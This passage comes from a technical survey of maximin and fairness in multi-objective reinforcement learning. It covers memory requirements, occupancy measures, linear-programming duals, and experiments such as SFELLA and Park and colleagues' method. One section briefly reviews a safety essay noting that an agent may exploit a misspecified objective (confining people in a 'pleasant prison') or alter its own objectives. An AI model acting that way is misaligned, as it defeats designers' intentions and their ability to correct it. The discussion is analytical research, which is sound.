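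*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a designer must apply the Gini function to the expected returns, because maximising the expected welfare of single runs cannot guarantee fairness. The two goals can have different best policies, but the Gini function is concave, like the minimum, so a policy with a high average score over single runs scores at least as high on its expected returns. The reverse does not hold.

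Equal and very unequal returns can also produce the same Gini score. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method that learns from the preferences of several teachers, reports a score of 4886 ± 412 over five training runs on a simulated running robot with two teachers, well above the score of the comparison method. Each weight is half the one before, so the lower return has weight 2/3 and the higher return 1/3. A score of 4886 could therefore mean a return of 4886 for each teacher, or zero for one and 14,658 for the other. Reporting the lowest return alongside the Gini score would distinguish these cases. The paper uses the score only as an extra check, and it describes the choice of welfare function and the treatment of the worst-off teacher as normative questions.

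### Soft maximin in test environments

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested smooth rules on small tasks that set a performance objective against a safety objective. Their most successful function, SFELLA, transforms the value x of each objective and adds up the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above zero, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

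A gain of 10 counts as 2.4, a loss of 1 as −1.7 and a loss of 10 as about −22,000. A second function, ELA, uses 1 − e^(−x) everywhere, so increasing an already large gain adds almost nothing. A third, SEBA, leaves performance unchanged and squares the safety penalty.

SFELLA weights losses more heavily than gains, but among positive values it behaves more like Nash welfare than like maximin. It scores P at 5.24, Q at 3.87 and R at 5.41, so it ranks R highest even though R has the lowest minimum.

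In the BreakableBottles task, the agent has to deliver two bottles by carrying them along a corridor. It can carry two at once, but then on each tile between the two ends it has a 10% chance of dropping one, and a dropped bottle breaks. The performance objective adds 25 for each delivery and subtracts 1 at every step, while the safety objective penalises bottles on the floor. A separate score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 50 for each bottle on the floor at the end. UnbreakableBottles is the same except that the agent can pick dropped bottles up again. In Doors, taking the quickest route means leaving doors open, and in Sokoban it means pushing a box into a corner from which the agent can't retrieve it.

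Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with an equally weighted sum and with an earlier thresholded method from Vamplew and others. The thresholded method first brings the safety objective up to a set level and only then improves performance. Smith and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 runs and repeated every experiment 100 times. The table gives the hidden score during and after training.

| Task | SFELLA, during | Thresholded, during | Sum, during | SFELLA, after | Thresholded, after | Sum, after |
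|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 27.42 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 43.64 | 43.63 | 43.70 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 25.00 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | 4.36 | 40.00 | −4.00 |

SFELLA learned faster than the thresholded method on three of the four tasks and ended level with it on those three. Its large advantage was in BreakableBottles, where the thresholded agent sometimes stopped making progress because, while it was still exploring, every action that would finish the task seemed too risky. When Smith and colleagues rounded SFELLA's safety values more coarsely, its score in BreakableBottles fell from 6.61 with the finest rounding to 1.39 with the coarsest. This supports their explanation that SFELLA learns faster because it responds to small changes in both objectives.

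SFELLA failed badly in Sokoban, largely because of the scale of the rewards. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the safety rewards by 10, its score during training rose from −10.29 to 10.92, slightly above the thresholded method. Multiplying them by 100 brought the score back down to 3.76. They write that SFELLA never did worse than the thresholded method at any scale in BreakableBottles, but in their results it scored −3.49 against the thresholded method's −0.48 when the safety rewards were 100 times larger. They had expected SFELLA to be most useful when scales change, and they concede that the results went against this. The thresholded method also needs calibration, because someone has to choose the threshold, and in these tasks it was already well tuned.

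In another experiment, an agent had to keep up its supplies of food and drink and could also collect gold. When gold was most valuable, the agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold tile using SFELLA, and 40 using MORE, an earlier function that produces the same behaviour as ELA. The SFELLA agent ended up with slightly less food and drink. The MORE agent visited the gold less often once gold's value passed a certain point, because a function that levels off for large gains leaves little reason to collect more. Ignoring extra gold is sensible if food and drink keep someone alive, but wasteful if all three are goods for sale.

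### The argument for safety, and the objections

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue in their AI safety forum essay, *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, that several objectives can protect against a badly specified one. An agent that pursues a single measure may find ways of raising it that its designers never wanted, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, an agent that maximises only human happiness might confine people in a pleasant prison. A second objective for autonomy would count against that plan, and penalising losses heavily would stop a gain in happiness from making up for the loss of autonomy.

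The argument is plausible when the measures go wrong in different ways. If happiness and autonomy both come from the same survey, an agent that manipulates the answers can raise both. The experiments with bottles and boxes do not show whether the argument is right, and the 2022 paper says that it did not test this claim directly. A strict minimum also prevents high scores on other objectives from making up for a low score on one, so if a faulty measure always reads low, the agent will try to raise that measure and neglect the rest.

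The essay notes that more objectives can make an agent's behaviour harder to predict, and that an agent might have an incentive to alter some of its own objectives. With enough objectives and a cautious enough rule, the agent might never act, although the essay suggests that such a deadlock could be a good time to ask a person. Above all, the designers have to put the objectives on suitable relative scales, a problem the essay calls unavoidable and still unsolved.

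One reader asked in the comments whether this is just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective, since an agent with a list of values V and a rule S for combining them is maximising S(V). A reply in defence of the essay was that its agent learns a separate value for each objective and combines them only when it chooses an action. That is a different way of learning, but it doesn't really answer the objection, because the agent still ranks its options by one number. A better answer is that S(V) need not be a sum of step-by-step rewards, which ordinary reinforcement learning relies on.

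The same reader saw two other advantages in keeping the values separate: people can inspect them, and people can change the combining rule while the agent is running. The first seems right, provided the learned values are accurate. The second is less certain, because a learned value predicts the future return assuming the agent will keep choosing by the rule it trained with. If someone changes the rule, those predictions may be wrong until the agent has trained again, unless it learned from the start to act under many different rules, as the network of Siddique and colleagues does for different preference weights.

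## Working out what the policy must remember

The minimum of several returns usually can't be written as a sum of per-step rewards, so the theorem that an agent can act optimally without remembering its past no longer applies. Some maximin agents need a record of their past rewards, but others need to know only the current time step, or need no memory at all if they can choose actions at random.

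### Luck on the first step

Vamplew and Foale give a small problem in which memory doubles the ESR score. On the first step, the agent receives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever action it takes, and moves to a second state. There it chooses between the same two rewards, and the run ends. Rewards are not discounted.

An agent that remembers the first reward chooses the other one. Its return is (4, 4) in every run, so its ESR score is 4. A memoryless agent can only choose (4, 0) with some fixed probability p. If luck gave it (4, 0), it balances the two objectives with probability 1 − p, and if luck gave it (0, 4), it does so with probability p. Otherwise one objective gets nothing. Its score is

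½ × 4(1 − p) + ½ × 4p = 2,

whatever p is. A clock doesn't help either, because the choice always comes on the second step.

If the first reward is (4, 0), the two options give totals of (8, 0) and (4, 4), and the second is better because its smaller component is 4 rather than 0. If the first reward is (0, 4), the totals are (4, 4) and (0, 8), so the first option is better. The best action therefore depends on the past reward, which would not happen with a single reward.

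The best policy can depend on past rewards even with only one objective, if the score is a non-linear function of the return. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) gives an example in which an agent collects 10 and then chooses between a sure 19 and a fair gamble between 30 and 10. The utility function is steepest between 10 and 20, where returns of 10, 19 and 20 have utilities of 10, 181 and 200. Above 20, the utility is ten times the return. When the first 10 is included, the gamble is better, with an expected utility of 300 against 290 for the sure reward. Without it, the sure reward is better, with 181 against 155. The need for memory comes from applying a non-linear function to each run's return, and having several objectives is only one reason to do that.

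### Why state, accrued reward and time are enough

An ESR agent never needs its whole history. Let z be its accrued reward before step t, with each reward discounted from the start of the run:

z = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁.

Let F be the return from step t onwards, discounted as if step t were the start. The return for the whole run is then z + γᵗF. By the Markov assumption, the distribution of F depends only on the current state and on how the agent acts from now on. If two histories have the same state, z and t, the agent can therefore achieve the same distributions of final return after either one, so the same future behaviour is best in both cases. Vamplew and Foale credit Geibel (2006) with the term "augmented state" for the combination of state and accrued reward.

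The augmented state also turns the task into an ordinary one. Let W(s, z, t) be the highest expected final minimum that the agent can reach from state s at step t with accrued reward z. Then

W(s, z, t) = the maximum over actions of the expected value of W(next state, z + γᵗ × reward, t + 1).

If the run has a last step, W equals the minimum of z at the end. In an endless discounted run, the rewards remaining at step t can change the minimum by at most γᵗM/(1 − γ), where M is the size of the largest possible reward. This bound shrinks to zero as t grows, so W approaches the minimum of z. An agent that always picks a maximising action therefore reaches the best possible score.

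This agent never has to randomise. Under ESR, a randomised policy's score is an average of the scores of deterministic policies, so at least one of those policies scores at least as high.

One of Rodriguez-Soto's theorems seems to contradict the luck problem. According to the theorem, every continuous utility function has an optimal memoryless policy under ESR, provided that memoryless policies can produce every return that other policies can. The luck problem meets these conditions, because the minimum is continuous and a memoryless coin toss can produce all three possible returns, (8, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 8). Yet remembering scores 4 and every memoryless policy scores 2. (Discounting the second reward changes these scores to 4γ and 2γ, so the gap remains.) In the proof, Rodriguez-Soto finds the best memoryless policy but doesn't compare it with policies that use memory. A memoryless agent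 can get (4, 4) sometimes, but not every time. Elsewhere in the paper, Rodriguez-Soto expects that algorithms for ESR will have to look for policies with memory.

### When an ESR agent can remember less

With a minimum, only the differences between the accrued rewards matter. Adding 10 to every objective raises the final minimum by 10 whatever the agent does next. An agent with two objectives can therefore store one number, the lead of the first over the second. In an endless discounted task it doesn't need the clock either, provided it divides the lead by γ after every step:

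new lead = (old lead + first reward − second reward)/γ.

The division accounts for discounting, which makes an old lead harder to make up because later rewards count for less. Remembering only the lead is enough here because the objectives are aggregated by their minimum. Under Nash welfare, the policy must also remember the levels of the accumulated rewards.

Vamplew and Foale mention two kinds of environment in which the agent may not need the accrued reward, because it is the same every time the agent reaches a given state. One kind gives no reward until the last step, so the minimum of the return is the discounted minimum of that last reward. ESR and RSR are therefore equal, and a deterministic memoryless policy is enough.

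The other kind is a fully deterministic environment, where the agent can plan the whole run in advance if it always starts from the same state. It then needs a schedule of actions, or just a memoryless policy if the planned run never visits a state twice. The three-action problem is deterministic but doesn't meet this second condition, because it has only one state and the agent returns to it at every step with a different accrued reward. If the starting state varies, two runs can reach the same state at the same time with different accrued rewards, and the agent may need to remember them.

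In some tasks, the state already includes the rewards earned so far, as in a game that displays both scores. A policy that uses those scores is formally memoryless because it depends only on the current state. In other tasks, one objective has the lowest return in every run whatever the agent does, so the agent can treat that objective as its only reward.

Under RSR, a deterministic memoryless policy is enough. The minimum at each step is a single number whose average depends only on the state and action, so this is an ordinary single-reward problem. In the luck problem, though, every policy scores the same under RSR, because the minimum is 0 at both steps.

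### Why a coin can replace memory under SER

SER depends only on average returns, and these depend only on the policy's occupancy measure. Let x(s, a) be its entry for action a in state s, kept here as an expected discounted count. If rᵢ(s, a) is the average reward on objective i for that action in that state, then

expected return on objective i = the sum over states and actions of x(s, a) × rᵢ(s, a).

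Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same SER score. For any policy that uses the past, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure.

To construct it, let X(s) be the sum of x(s, a) over all actions, which is the expected discounted number of visits to s. The memoryless policy takes action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = x(s, a)/X(s).

If the original policy never visits s, the copy can use any action there. The copy takes each action as often as the original does on average, but does not account for the circumstances in which the original took it.

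It remains to check that the copy visits the states equally often. A visit to a state s′ is either the start of the run or the result of an action one step earlier, so every policy satisfies

X(s′) = P(start in s′) + γ × the sum over s and a of x(s, a) × P(s′ | s, a).

By definition, x(s, a) equals X(s) × π(a | s). Substituting this into the equation shows that the original's visit numbers satisfy the same equation as the copy's. That equation has only one solution. Suppose there were two, and let D be the sum over all states of the absolute differences between them. Applying the equation to both solutions multiplies D by at most γ, but it also leaves both solutions unchanged. So D ≤ γD, and since γ < 1, D must be zero.

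*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits the proof of this result to Borkar (1988), who worked with countably many states, and notes that the proof carries over to much more general state spaces. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) also gives a general proof.

The theorem requires all objectives to share one discount factor, since otherwise each factor has its own occupancy measure and one memoryless policy may not match them all. If the task stops after a fixed number of steps, the copy must also depend on the time step, which makes it a randomised schedule. The probability of starting in each state must also be fixed. Rodriguez-Soto incorrectly states a stronger version, in which one memoryless policy matches the original's expected returns from every state at once. Suppose states A and B both lead to C, where the agent can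 take (1, 0) or (0, 1). An agent with memory can take (1, 0) after starting in A and (0, 1) after starting in B. A memoryless agent behaves the same way in C after either start, so its expected returns from A and B are equal. The mistake does not affect Rodriguez-Soto's main results for SER, which need only one starting state at a time.

In the luck problem, the agent with memory takes each of the two actions in half of its runs, so its memoryless copy chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The first step and the coin toss each give (2, 2) on average, so the expected return is (4, 4) and the SER score is 4, as high as with memory. Under ESR, the memoryless copy scores only 2.

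Roijers and colleagues give an example that is meant to show the value of memory for a minimum of expected returns. An agent arrives in a state with an accrued reward of either (5, 0) or (3, 3) and can take (4, 4) or (0, 5). If the two histories are equally likely, an agent that takes (0, 5) in the first case and (4, 4) in the second has an expected return of (6, 6). But a memoryless coin toss between the two actions also gives (6, 6). Under SER, memory helps here only if the agent may not randomise, in which case the best memoryless policy always takes (4, 4) and scores 5.5. Under ESR, memory helps even if the agent may randomise, because the best score is 6 with memory and 5.5 without it.

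In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly consider an agent that can take one unit of reward on either of two objectives. They write that its best choice under maximin may depend on how much of each it already has. However, they define maximin as the minimum of expected returns, and their policies can randomise but have no memory. By the theorem, tossing a fair coin at every step is then as good as any policy with memory. The remark would be right if the agent could not randomise or if the designer took the minimum within each run. Even then, a deterministic agent in their example needs only a fixed schedule, because it knows in advance what it will have received by each step.

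Skalse and Abate use the remark to explain why no single Markov reward can replace maximin, but the coin toss explains this better. In their example, tossing a coin does better under maximin than both deterministic memoryless policies, whereas a single Markov reward always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless.

### When the agent may not randomise

A hospital may refuse to let a coin decide a patient's treatment. A deterministic agent can then often use the clock to share out the reward. Roijers and colleagues show this with the three-action problem, following White. Always taking (1, 1) gives each objective a return of 1/(1 − γ). Alternating between (3, 0) and (0, 3), starting with (3, 0), gives

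(3/(1 − γ²), 3γ/(1 − γ²)).

The second number is lower, and it exceeds 1/(1 − γ) when 3γ > 1 + γ, or γ > 0.5. With γ = 0.9, alternating gives about (15.8, 14.2), compared with (10, 10) for always taking (1, 1).

The threshold of 0.5 applies to strict alternation, not to every schedule. Taking (3, 0) once and (0, 3) forever after gives a minimum return of 3γ/(1 − γ) when γ is at most 0.5, which beats always taking (1, 1) when γ exceeds one third. With γ = 0.4, for example, the returns are (3, 2), compared with about (1.67, 1.67). Below one third, always taking (1, 1) is best, because later rewards are discounted too heavily to make up for an objective receiving nothing in the first step.

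When γ is at least 0.5, a deterministic agent can exactly match the SER score of tossing a coin at every step by always giving the next reward to the objective with the lower discounted return so far. With γ = 0.9 and ties going to the first objective, it starts with a1, a2, a2, a1, a2, a1, a1, a2, and both returns approach 15. The choices are the same in every run, so the designer can write them down as a schedule. This schedule scores 15 under both SER and ESR, whereas tossing a coin at every step scores 15 under SER but only about 12 under ESR.

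If rewards or transitions are random, remembering only the time step may not be enough. In the luck problem under SER, a deterministic schedule chooses the same action in every run, so its expected return is (6, 2) or (2, 6) and its score is 2. An agent that remembers the first reward scores 4 because it can use that random reward in place of a coin flip to choose its action.

Vamplew and Foale mention an earlier proposal, by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, for SER with random rewards. It replaces the actual accrued reward with the sum of the average rewards for the transitions the agent has made. In the luck problem, this removes the benefit of memory. The average first reward is (2, 2) regardless of which reward the agent receives, so a deterministic agent using this record makes the same choice every time and scores 2.

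An agent can benefit from remembering more than its actual accrued reward. Suppose it passes through one of two rooms, each with probability one half and no reward, and then enters a hall where it must choose a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4). An agent that remembers the room can choose (4, 0) after one and (0, 4) after the other, for an expected return of (2, 2). A deterministic agent that knows only the state, the accrued reward and the time always makes the same choice, so one objective has a return of zero. Under SER without randomising, an agent may therefore benefit from remembering any chance event, including events unrelated to reward.

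This also casts doubt on what a ban on randomising achieves. If a doctor may not toss a coin to choose a treatment, it seems odd to let the choice depend on which door the patient came in by, though that policy is formally deterministic. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) shows that deterministic policies suffice in atomless problems, even with several criteria, so a ban doesn't worsen the best achievable result. In an atomless problem, the chance of reaching any one exact state is zero, as with a temperature measured to endless decimal places. Intuitively, the policy can use the far decimal places in place of a coin toss.

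A designer who allows randomising but dislikes it can also keep it rare. Roijers and colleagues report a result by Feinberg and Shwartz (1995) for problems with one objective to maximise and M others that must reach set levels. A policy needs at most M random choices, all within some finite number of steps, and can be deterministic and memoryless after that. Such policies can reach every Pareto-optimal expected return, so an agent with three objectives should need at most two random choices in a run.

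### The taxonomy of Roijers and colleagues

Roijers and colleagues classify these results by the rule for combining expected returns, whether the agent may randomise, and whether the designer knows the rule's weights before training. If the weights are unknown, the algorithm must return a set of policies that includes a good one for every possible choice of weights. A rule is increasing if it never gives a lower score when some objective improves and none gets worse.

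| Rule | Policies allowed | Weights known | Weights unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Deterministic or randomised | One deterministic memoryless policy | A set of deterministic memoryless policies |
| Any increasing rule | Deterministic only | One deterministic policy that may depend on time or history | A set of such policies, covering every Pareto-optimal return |
| Any increasing rule | Deterministic or randomised | A mixture of deterministic memoryless policies | The same set as for a weighted sum, plus mixtures of its members |

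The minimum belongs in the last two rows. In a mixture, the agent draws one deterministic policy at random when the run begins and follows it to the end. The agent has to remember which policy it drew, so a mixture is not quite memoryless, but by the occupancy-measure theorem there is a memoryless policy with the same expected returns.

The last row is useful because a designer who allows randomising can start from ordinary weighted sums, although there may be no single weighted sum that identifies the maximin policy. In the three-action problem, the set contains the policies "always take a1" and "always take a2", and an even mixture of them is the maximin policy under SER.

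The taxonomy applies the rule to expected returns, so it does not cover ESR. Roijers and colleagues add that a policy may gain from using past rewards whether or not it can randomise. But for SER with one discount factor, a policy that can randomise gains nothing from using past rewards, by the occupancy-measure theorem.

### How many runs count

The n-run score of Mutti and colleagues covers the cases between ESR and SER, and the luck problem shows how the value of memory changes as n grows. An agent that remembers gets (4, 4) every time and scores 4 for any n. For a memoryless agent that tosses a fair coin, the formula from the two-step version of the three-action problem applies, with 4 in place of 3:

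4 × (1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ).

| Runs that count | Remembering | Tossing a coin | Gain from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.30 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 4 | 3.77 | 0.23 |

Keeping a record of past rewards might not be worth the trouble at a junction that the same drivers cross every day, but it doubles the score for a treatment that a patient has only once. If ten runs are scored together and the agent can carry its record from one to the next, they form one long run, and the accrued reward should cover all ten.

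*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends the point to tasks with no last step. In a general-utility problem, the score can be any function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) deals with the case in which only one run counts. It recasts the problem as an equivalent "occupancy MDP", whose state includes the agent's record of its visits so far, and solves it with a search that plans ahead during the run.

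For maximin, the agent can remember its accrued reward instead of its discounted visits, which takes one number per objective rather than one for every state-action pair. If the state and action fix the reward, the agent can calculate its accrued reward from those visits. When rewards are random, however, the visits may not determine the accrued reward. In the luck problem, the agent visits the same two states in every run, so it cannot tell from its visits which reward it received.

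### When a best policy exists

The comparisons so far have assumed that a best policy exists. Rodriguez-Soto proves that under SER one always exists from a given starting state if the utility function is continuous (has no sudden jumps). The achievable expected returns form a polytope, which is bounded and includes its edges, and a continuous function on such a set always reaches a maximum. By the occupancy-measure theorem, some memoryless policy, possibly randomised, achieves that maximum. The minimum, the generalised Gini function and soft maximin are all continuous.

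A utility function with a jump may have no best policy. In one of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the agent acts once, taking either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and its utility for an expected return of (x, y) is x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is above zero. If it takes (1, 0) with probability p, its utility is 2 − p/2 when p is above zero but only 1 when p is exactly zero. Any policy that earns the bonus can therefore be improved by making p smaller while keeping it above zero. A designer could create this problem by adding a fixed bonus for giving every group something, however little. The last row of the taxonomy is therefore slightly too strong, since this utility function is increasing but has no best mixture.

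The same problem arises under ESR when the utility function has jumps. In another example, the agent chooses between rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1000) at every step forever, with γ = 0.1. Its utility is the sum of the two returns if both are above zero, and negative otherwise. The agent therefore needs to take (1, 0) once, but the later it does so, the better. Taking it only at the first step gives a utility of 112.1, only at the second 1011.2, and only at the third 1101.1. With longer delays, the utility approaches 1111.1 without reaching it. Rodriguez-Soto says that all memoryless policies have negative utility here, but this is true only of deterministic ones. An agent that takes (1, 0) with a small fixed probability at each step is certain to take it eventually. No policy of any kind reaches 1111.1, so the conclusion that no optimal policy exists still holds.

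A policy can also be best from the start of a run without being best from a later state. Suppose that in the luck problem the first reward is always (4, 0). From the start, the best plan is to take (0, 4) next, for a return of (4, 4). But if we start from the second state and ignore the first reward, a coin toss is better, because its expected return is (2, 2) and the plan's is (0, 4). Rodriguez-Soto calls such plans "contradictory", proves that some smooth and increasing utility functions have no policy that is best from every state, and recommends new algorithms that check for this.

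For maximin, this recommendation seems wrong in most cases, because the first objective has already received 4 and an agent that tossed the coin would end with an expected return of (6, 2). The check is useful if a run could also start in the second state, for example if new people arrive there who received none of the earlier reward.

Rodriguez-Soto also studies which preferences a utility function can capture. One theorem states that if a preference can rank any two options consistently and has a best policy from each state, then some utility function has exactly the same best policies, under SER or ESR depending on how the preference compares policies. This is false for ESR. In a single choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1), a person who prefers the policy with the higher minimum expected reward has only one best policy, which is to flip a fair coin. Under ESR, the coin flip's score is the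 average of the two actions' scores, so at least one action scores as well as the coin flip, which therefore cannot be the only best policy. The proof gives each lottery its own score, but under ESR the scores of the outcomes determine the score of every lottery. The construction works for SER, but it gives a score of 0 to everything that is not best from some state, so the designer would have to know the best policies before writing down the function.

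### What to remember in each case

The table lists the minimum information a maximin agent needs in general when it has one discount factor and an endless task. In the third column, "deterministic" means that the starting state, rewards and transitions involve no chance. If the task stops after a fixed number of steps, the agent in every row may also need to know the current time step, as with a single reward.

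| Criterion | May the agent randomise? | Environment | What the agent must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSR | Yes or no | Deterministic or random | Nothing |
| SER | Yes | Deterministic or random | Nothing |
| SER | No | Deterministic | The time step |
| SER | No | Random | Possibly the whole history |
| ESR | Yes or no | Deterministic | The time step |
| ESR | Yes or no | Random | The accrued reward and the time step |

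## Computing a policy that raises the lowest expected return

By the occupancy-measure theorem, an agent that may randomise needs no memory under SER. A designer can therefore find the best occupancy measure and compute the policy from it. If the designer knows the transition probabilities and the average rewards, this search is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. Otherwise, the agent has to learn from experience or recorded data, and the programme's second form, called its dual, provides a way to do so.

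### The linear programme

The expected return on each objective is linear in the occupancy measure x(s, a). The minimum of several returns is not linear, but an extra variable c, called a slack variable, can stand in for it:

maximise c, subject to

- the sum over s and a of x(s, a) × rᵢ(s, a) ≥ c, for every objective i
- the sum over a of x(s′, a) = P(start in s′) + γ × the sum over s and a of x(s, a) × P(s′ | s, a), for every state s′
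- x(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state and action.

Under the first condition, the largest possible c is the lowest return. The second condition, the visit-counting equation from the previous section, ensures that some policy has the occupancy measure x. Maximin adds one variable, plus one condition for each objective, to the programme for a single reward.

*Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) gives the example of two jobs that compete for one machine. Suppose a step on the machine earns 4 for the first job's owner or 1 for the second's. The programme gives the first job the machine with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8, so each owner expects 0.8 per step. A controller that maximised the total would always run the first job.

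### An opponent who chooses the weights

Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme with the same optimal value. Park and colleagues derive it for maximin. Its variables are a value v(s) for each state and a weight wᵢ for each objective:

minimise the sum over s of P(start in s) × v(s), subject to

- v(s) ≥ the sum over i of wᵢ × rᵢ(s, a) + γ × the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′), for every state and action
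- wᵢ ≥ 0, for every objective, and the weights add up to 1.

For fixed weights, the smallest v that meets the first condition solves the Bellman optimality equation for the weighted reward. Let L(w) be the highest weighted return that any policy can reach with weights w. The dual problem is then to find the weights that minimize L(w).

This can be read as a game in which the agent chooses a policy, an opponent chooses the weights, and the agent's payoff is its weighted return. If the agent goes first, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest return, so the payoff is the policy's SER score. If the opponent goes first, the agent chooses the best policy for those weights, and the payoff is L(w). Because the two programmes have the same optimal value, the order of play doesn't affect the payoff if the agent can randomise. If the agent had to use a deterministic memoryless policy in the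 three-action problem with γ = 0.9, it would get 10 by going first and 15 by going second.

In the two-job example, the agent's best weighted reward per step is the larger of 4w₁ and w₂. The opponent minimizes this by setting the two equal, with w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.8, which again gives a value of 0.8.

An objective whose return is above the minimum has a weight of zero in the solution, since the opponent could otherwise lower the payoff by moving that weight to an objective with a lower return. The objectives that tie for lowest share the weight, and more of it goes to those that are harder to raise, like the second job. Each weight also measures how much the minimum can rise per unit of extra return given to its objective. The second job's weight is 0.8, so if its owner received an extra 0.1 per step, the programme could raise the minimum by 0.8 × 0.1, to 0.88.

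Park and colleagues prove that L is convex and piecewise linear. Each deterministic memoryless policy has a weighted return that is linear in the weights, and L is the highest of these returns at each choice of weights. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so an algorithm can find the weights that minimize L by moving downhill. The slope of L in the direction of wᵢ is the return on objective i under the policy that is best for the current weights. Moving downhill therefore shifts weight from objectives with high returns to those with low returns.

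### When the right weights give the wrong policy

Finding the weights does not always reveal the policy. In the three-action problem, with weights w and 1 − w, the best weighted return is

L(w) = 3 × max(w, 1 − w)/(1 − γ).

This is smallest at w = ½, where it equals the correct maximin value, 3/(2(1 − γ)), or 15 with γ = 0.9. But a greedy agent, which takes an action with the highest weighted value and breaks ties the same way each time, takes either a1 or a2 forever, so its lowest expected return is 0. Slightly unequal weights lead to the same result.

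Park and colleagues solve this by rewarding randomness. The entropy of a policy in a given state is −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. They add the expected discounted entropy, multiplied by a small number τ called the temperature, to the minimum return. For any given weights, there is then only one best policy:

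π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ)/(the sum over actions b of exp(Q(s, b)/τ)).

Here Q(s, a) is the highest weighted return, including future entropy bonuses, that the agent can expect after taking a in s. In the three-action problem, a1 and a2 each have probability 1/(2 + e^(−1/(2τ))), which approaches ½ as τ shrinks.

The method can find uneven mixtures even though the formula gives tied actions equal probabilities. In the two-job example with τ = 0.1, the best weight on the first job falls from 0.2 to about 0.172. The second job then has a slightly higher weighted reward, so the formula gives the first job probability 0.2 and the second 0.8.

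A low temperature brings the policy closer to the true maximin policy but also magnifies the effect of errors in the weights. The table gives the lowest return in the three-action problem with γ = 0.9, first with the correct weights and then with slightly wrong ones.

| Temperature τ | Weights 0.50 and 0.50 | Weights 0.51 and 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.84 | 13.49 |
| 0.1 | 14.98 | 10.63 |
| 0.01 | 15.00 | 0.07 |

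At the lowest temperature, an error of 0.01 in the weights brings back nearly the whole problem. The best temperature τ therefore depends on how precisely the agent can learn the weights. It also depends on the size of the rewards, since multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing τ by ten.

Park and colleagues write that they lowered the temperature during training so that its effect would fade. But according to their implementation details for the traffic task, the temperature in the learning updates stayed at 0.1, and only a separate exploration temperature fell, from 5 to 0.1.

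### Learning the weights and the policy together

The algorithm of Park and colleagues is model-free, so it needs only experience, not the transition probabilities or the reward function. It alternates between improving the policy for the current weights and improving the weights. A neural network called the main network estimates Q. The numbers below are the settings for the traffic task.

1. Start with equal weights and train the main network on the weighted reward for 50 steps.
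2. Act according to the current policy and store the results in a memory of up to 50,000 steps.
3. Create 20 slightly different sets of weights by adding small random numbers to the current ones.
4. Make 20 copies of the main network, and give each copy one training update with its own set of weights and the same stored experience.
5. Use each copy to estimate the value of the starting state.
6. Fit a linear regression of these 20 values on the weights. Its coefficients estimate the slopes of L.
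7. Move the weights a small distance downhill, adjust them so that they are non-negative and add up to 1, and discard the copies.
8. Give the main network three training updates with the new weights, and return to step 2.

Park and colleagues prove that the regression coefficients approach the slopes of a smoothed version of L as the number of perturbed weights grows. The proof assumes exact values of L, but each copy gets only one training update, which can't show the full long-run effect of changing the weights. The theorem therefore supports the idea behind the algorithm but doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the maximin policy.

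The copies may also be unnecessary. Each slope of L is the expected return on one objective under the best policy for the current weights, even with the entropy bonus. An agent whose policy is close to that one could therefore estimate the slopes by averaging its recent returns on each objective. Park and colleagues consider the slopes hard to derive because L has no known formula, but this estimate doesn't require one.

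The copies lengthen a run only slightly when the simulator is slow. They raised the time for a 300-step run from 60.3 to 65.4 seconds in the traffic task, but from 1.3 to 6.7 seconds in a faster simulation of two animal species.

### What the experiments show

Park and colleagues compared their method with two versions of deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm that trains a neural network to predict returns. One version maximised the average of the rewards. The other, MDQN, was designed to maximise the expected value of the lowest return in each run (ESR) rather than the lowest expected return (SER).

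| Task | What the numbers measure | Maximin method | MDQN | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Room | Items of type 1 and type 2 collected | 0.96 and 2.88 | 0.64 and 0.60 | 0.76 and 2.56 |
| Species Conservation | Returns for the two species | 27 and 38 | 22 and 29 | 4 and 87 |
| Traffic signal | Return of the worst-served road | −1455 | −1837 | −2397 |

In Four-Room, the agent explores a maze with one item of type 1 near one exit and three items of type 2 near another. The maximin method did better on both objectives than either alternative. But the task is a poor test of maximin as a goal, because the agent can collect all four items, which is best for the minimum, the average and each objective separately. The agent trained on the average reward did worse because it learned less well, not because its objective has a different best policy. Maximin doesn't require the third type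 2 item, since returns of (0.96, 0.96) would have the same minimum as (0.96, 2.88).

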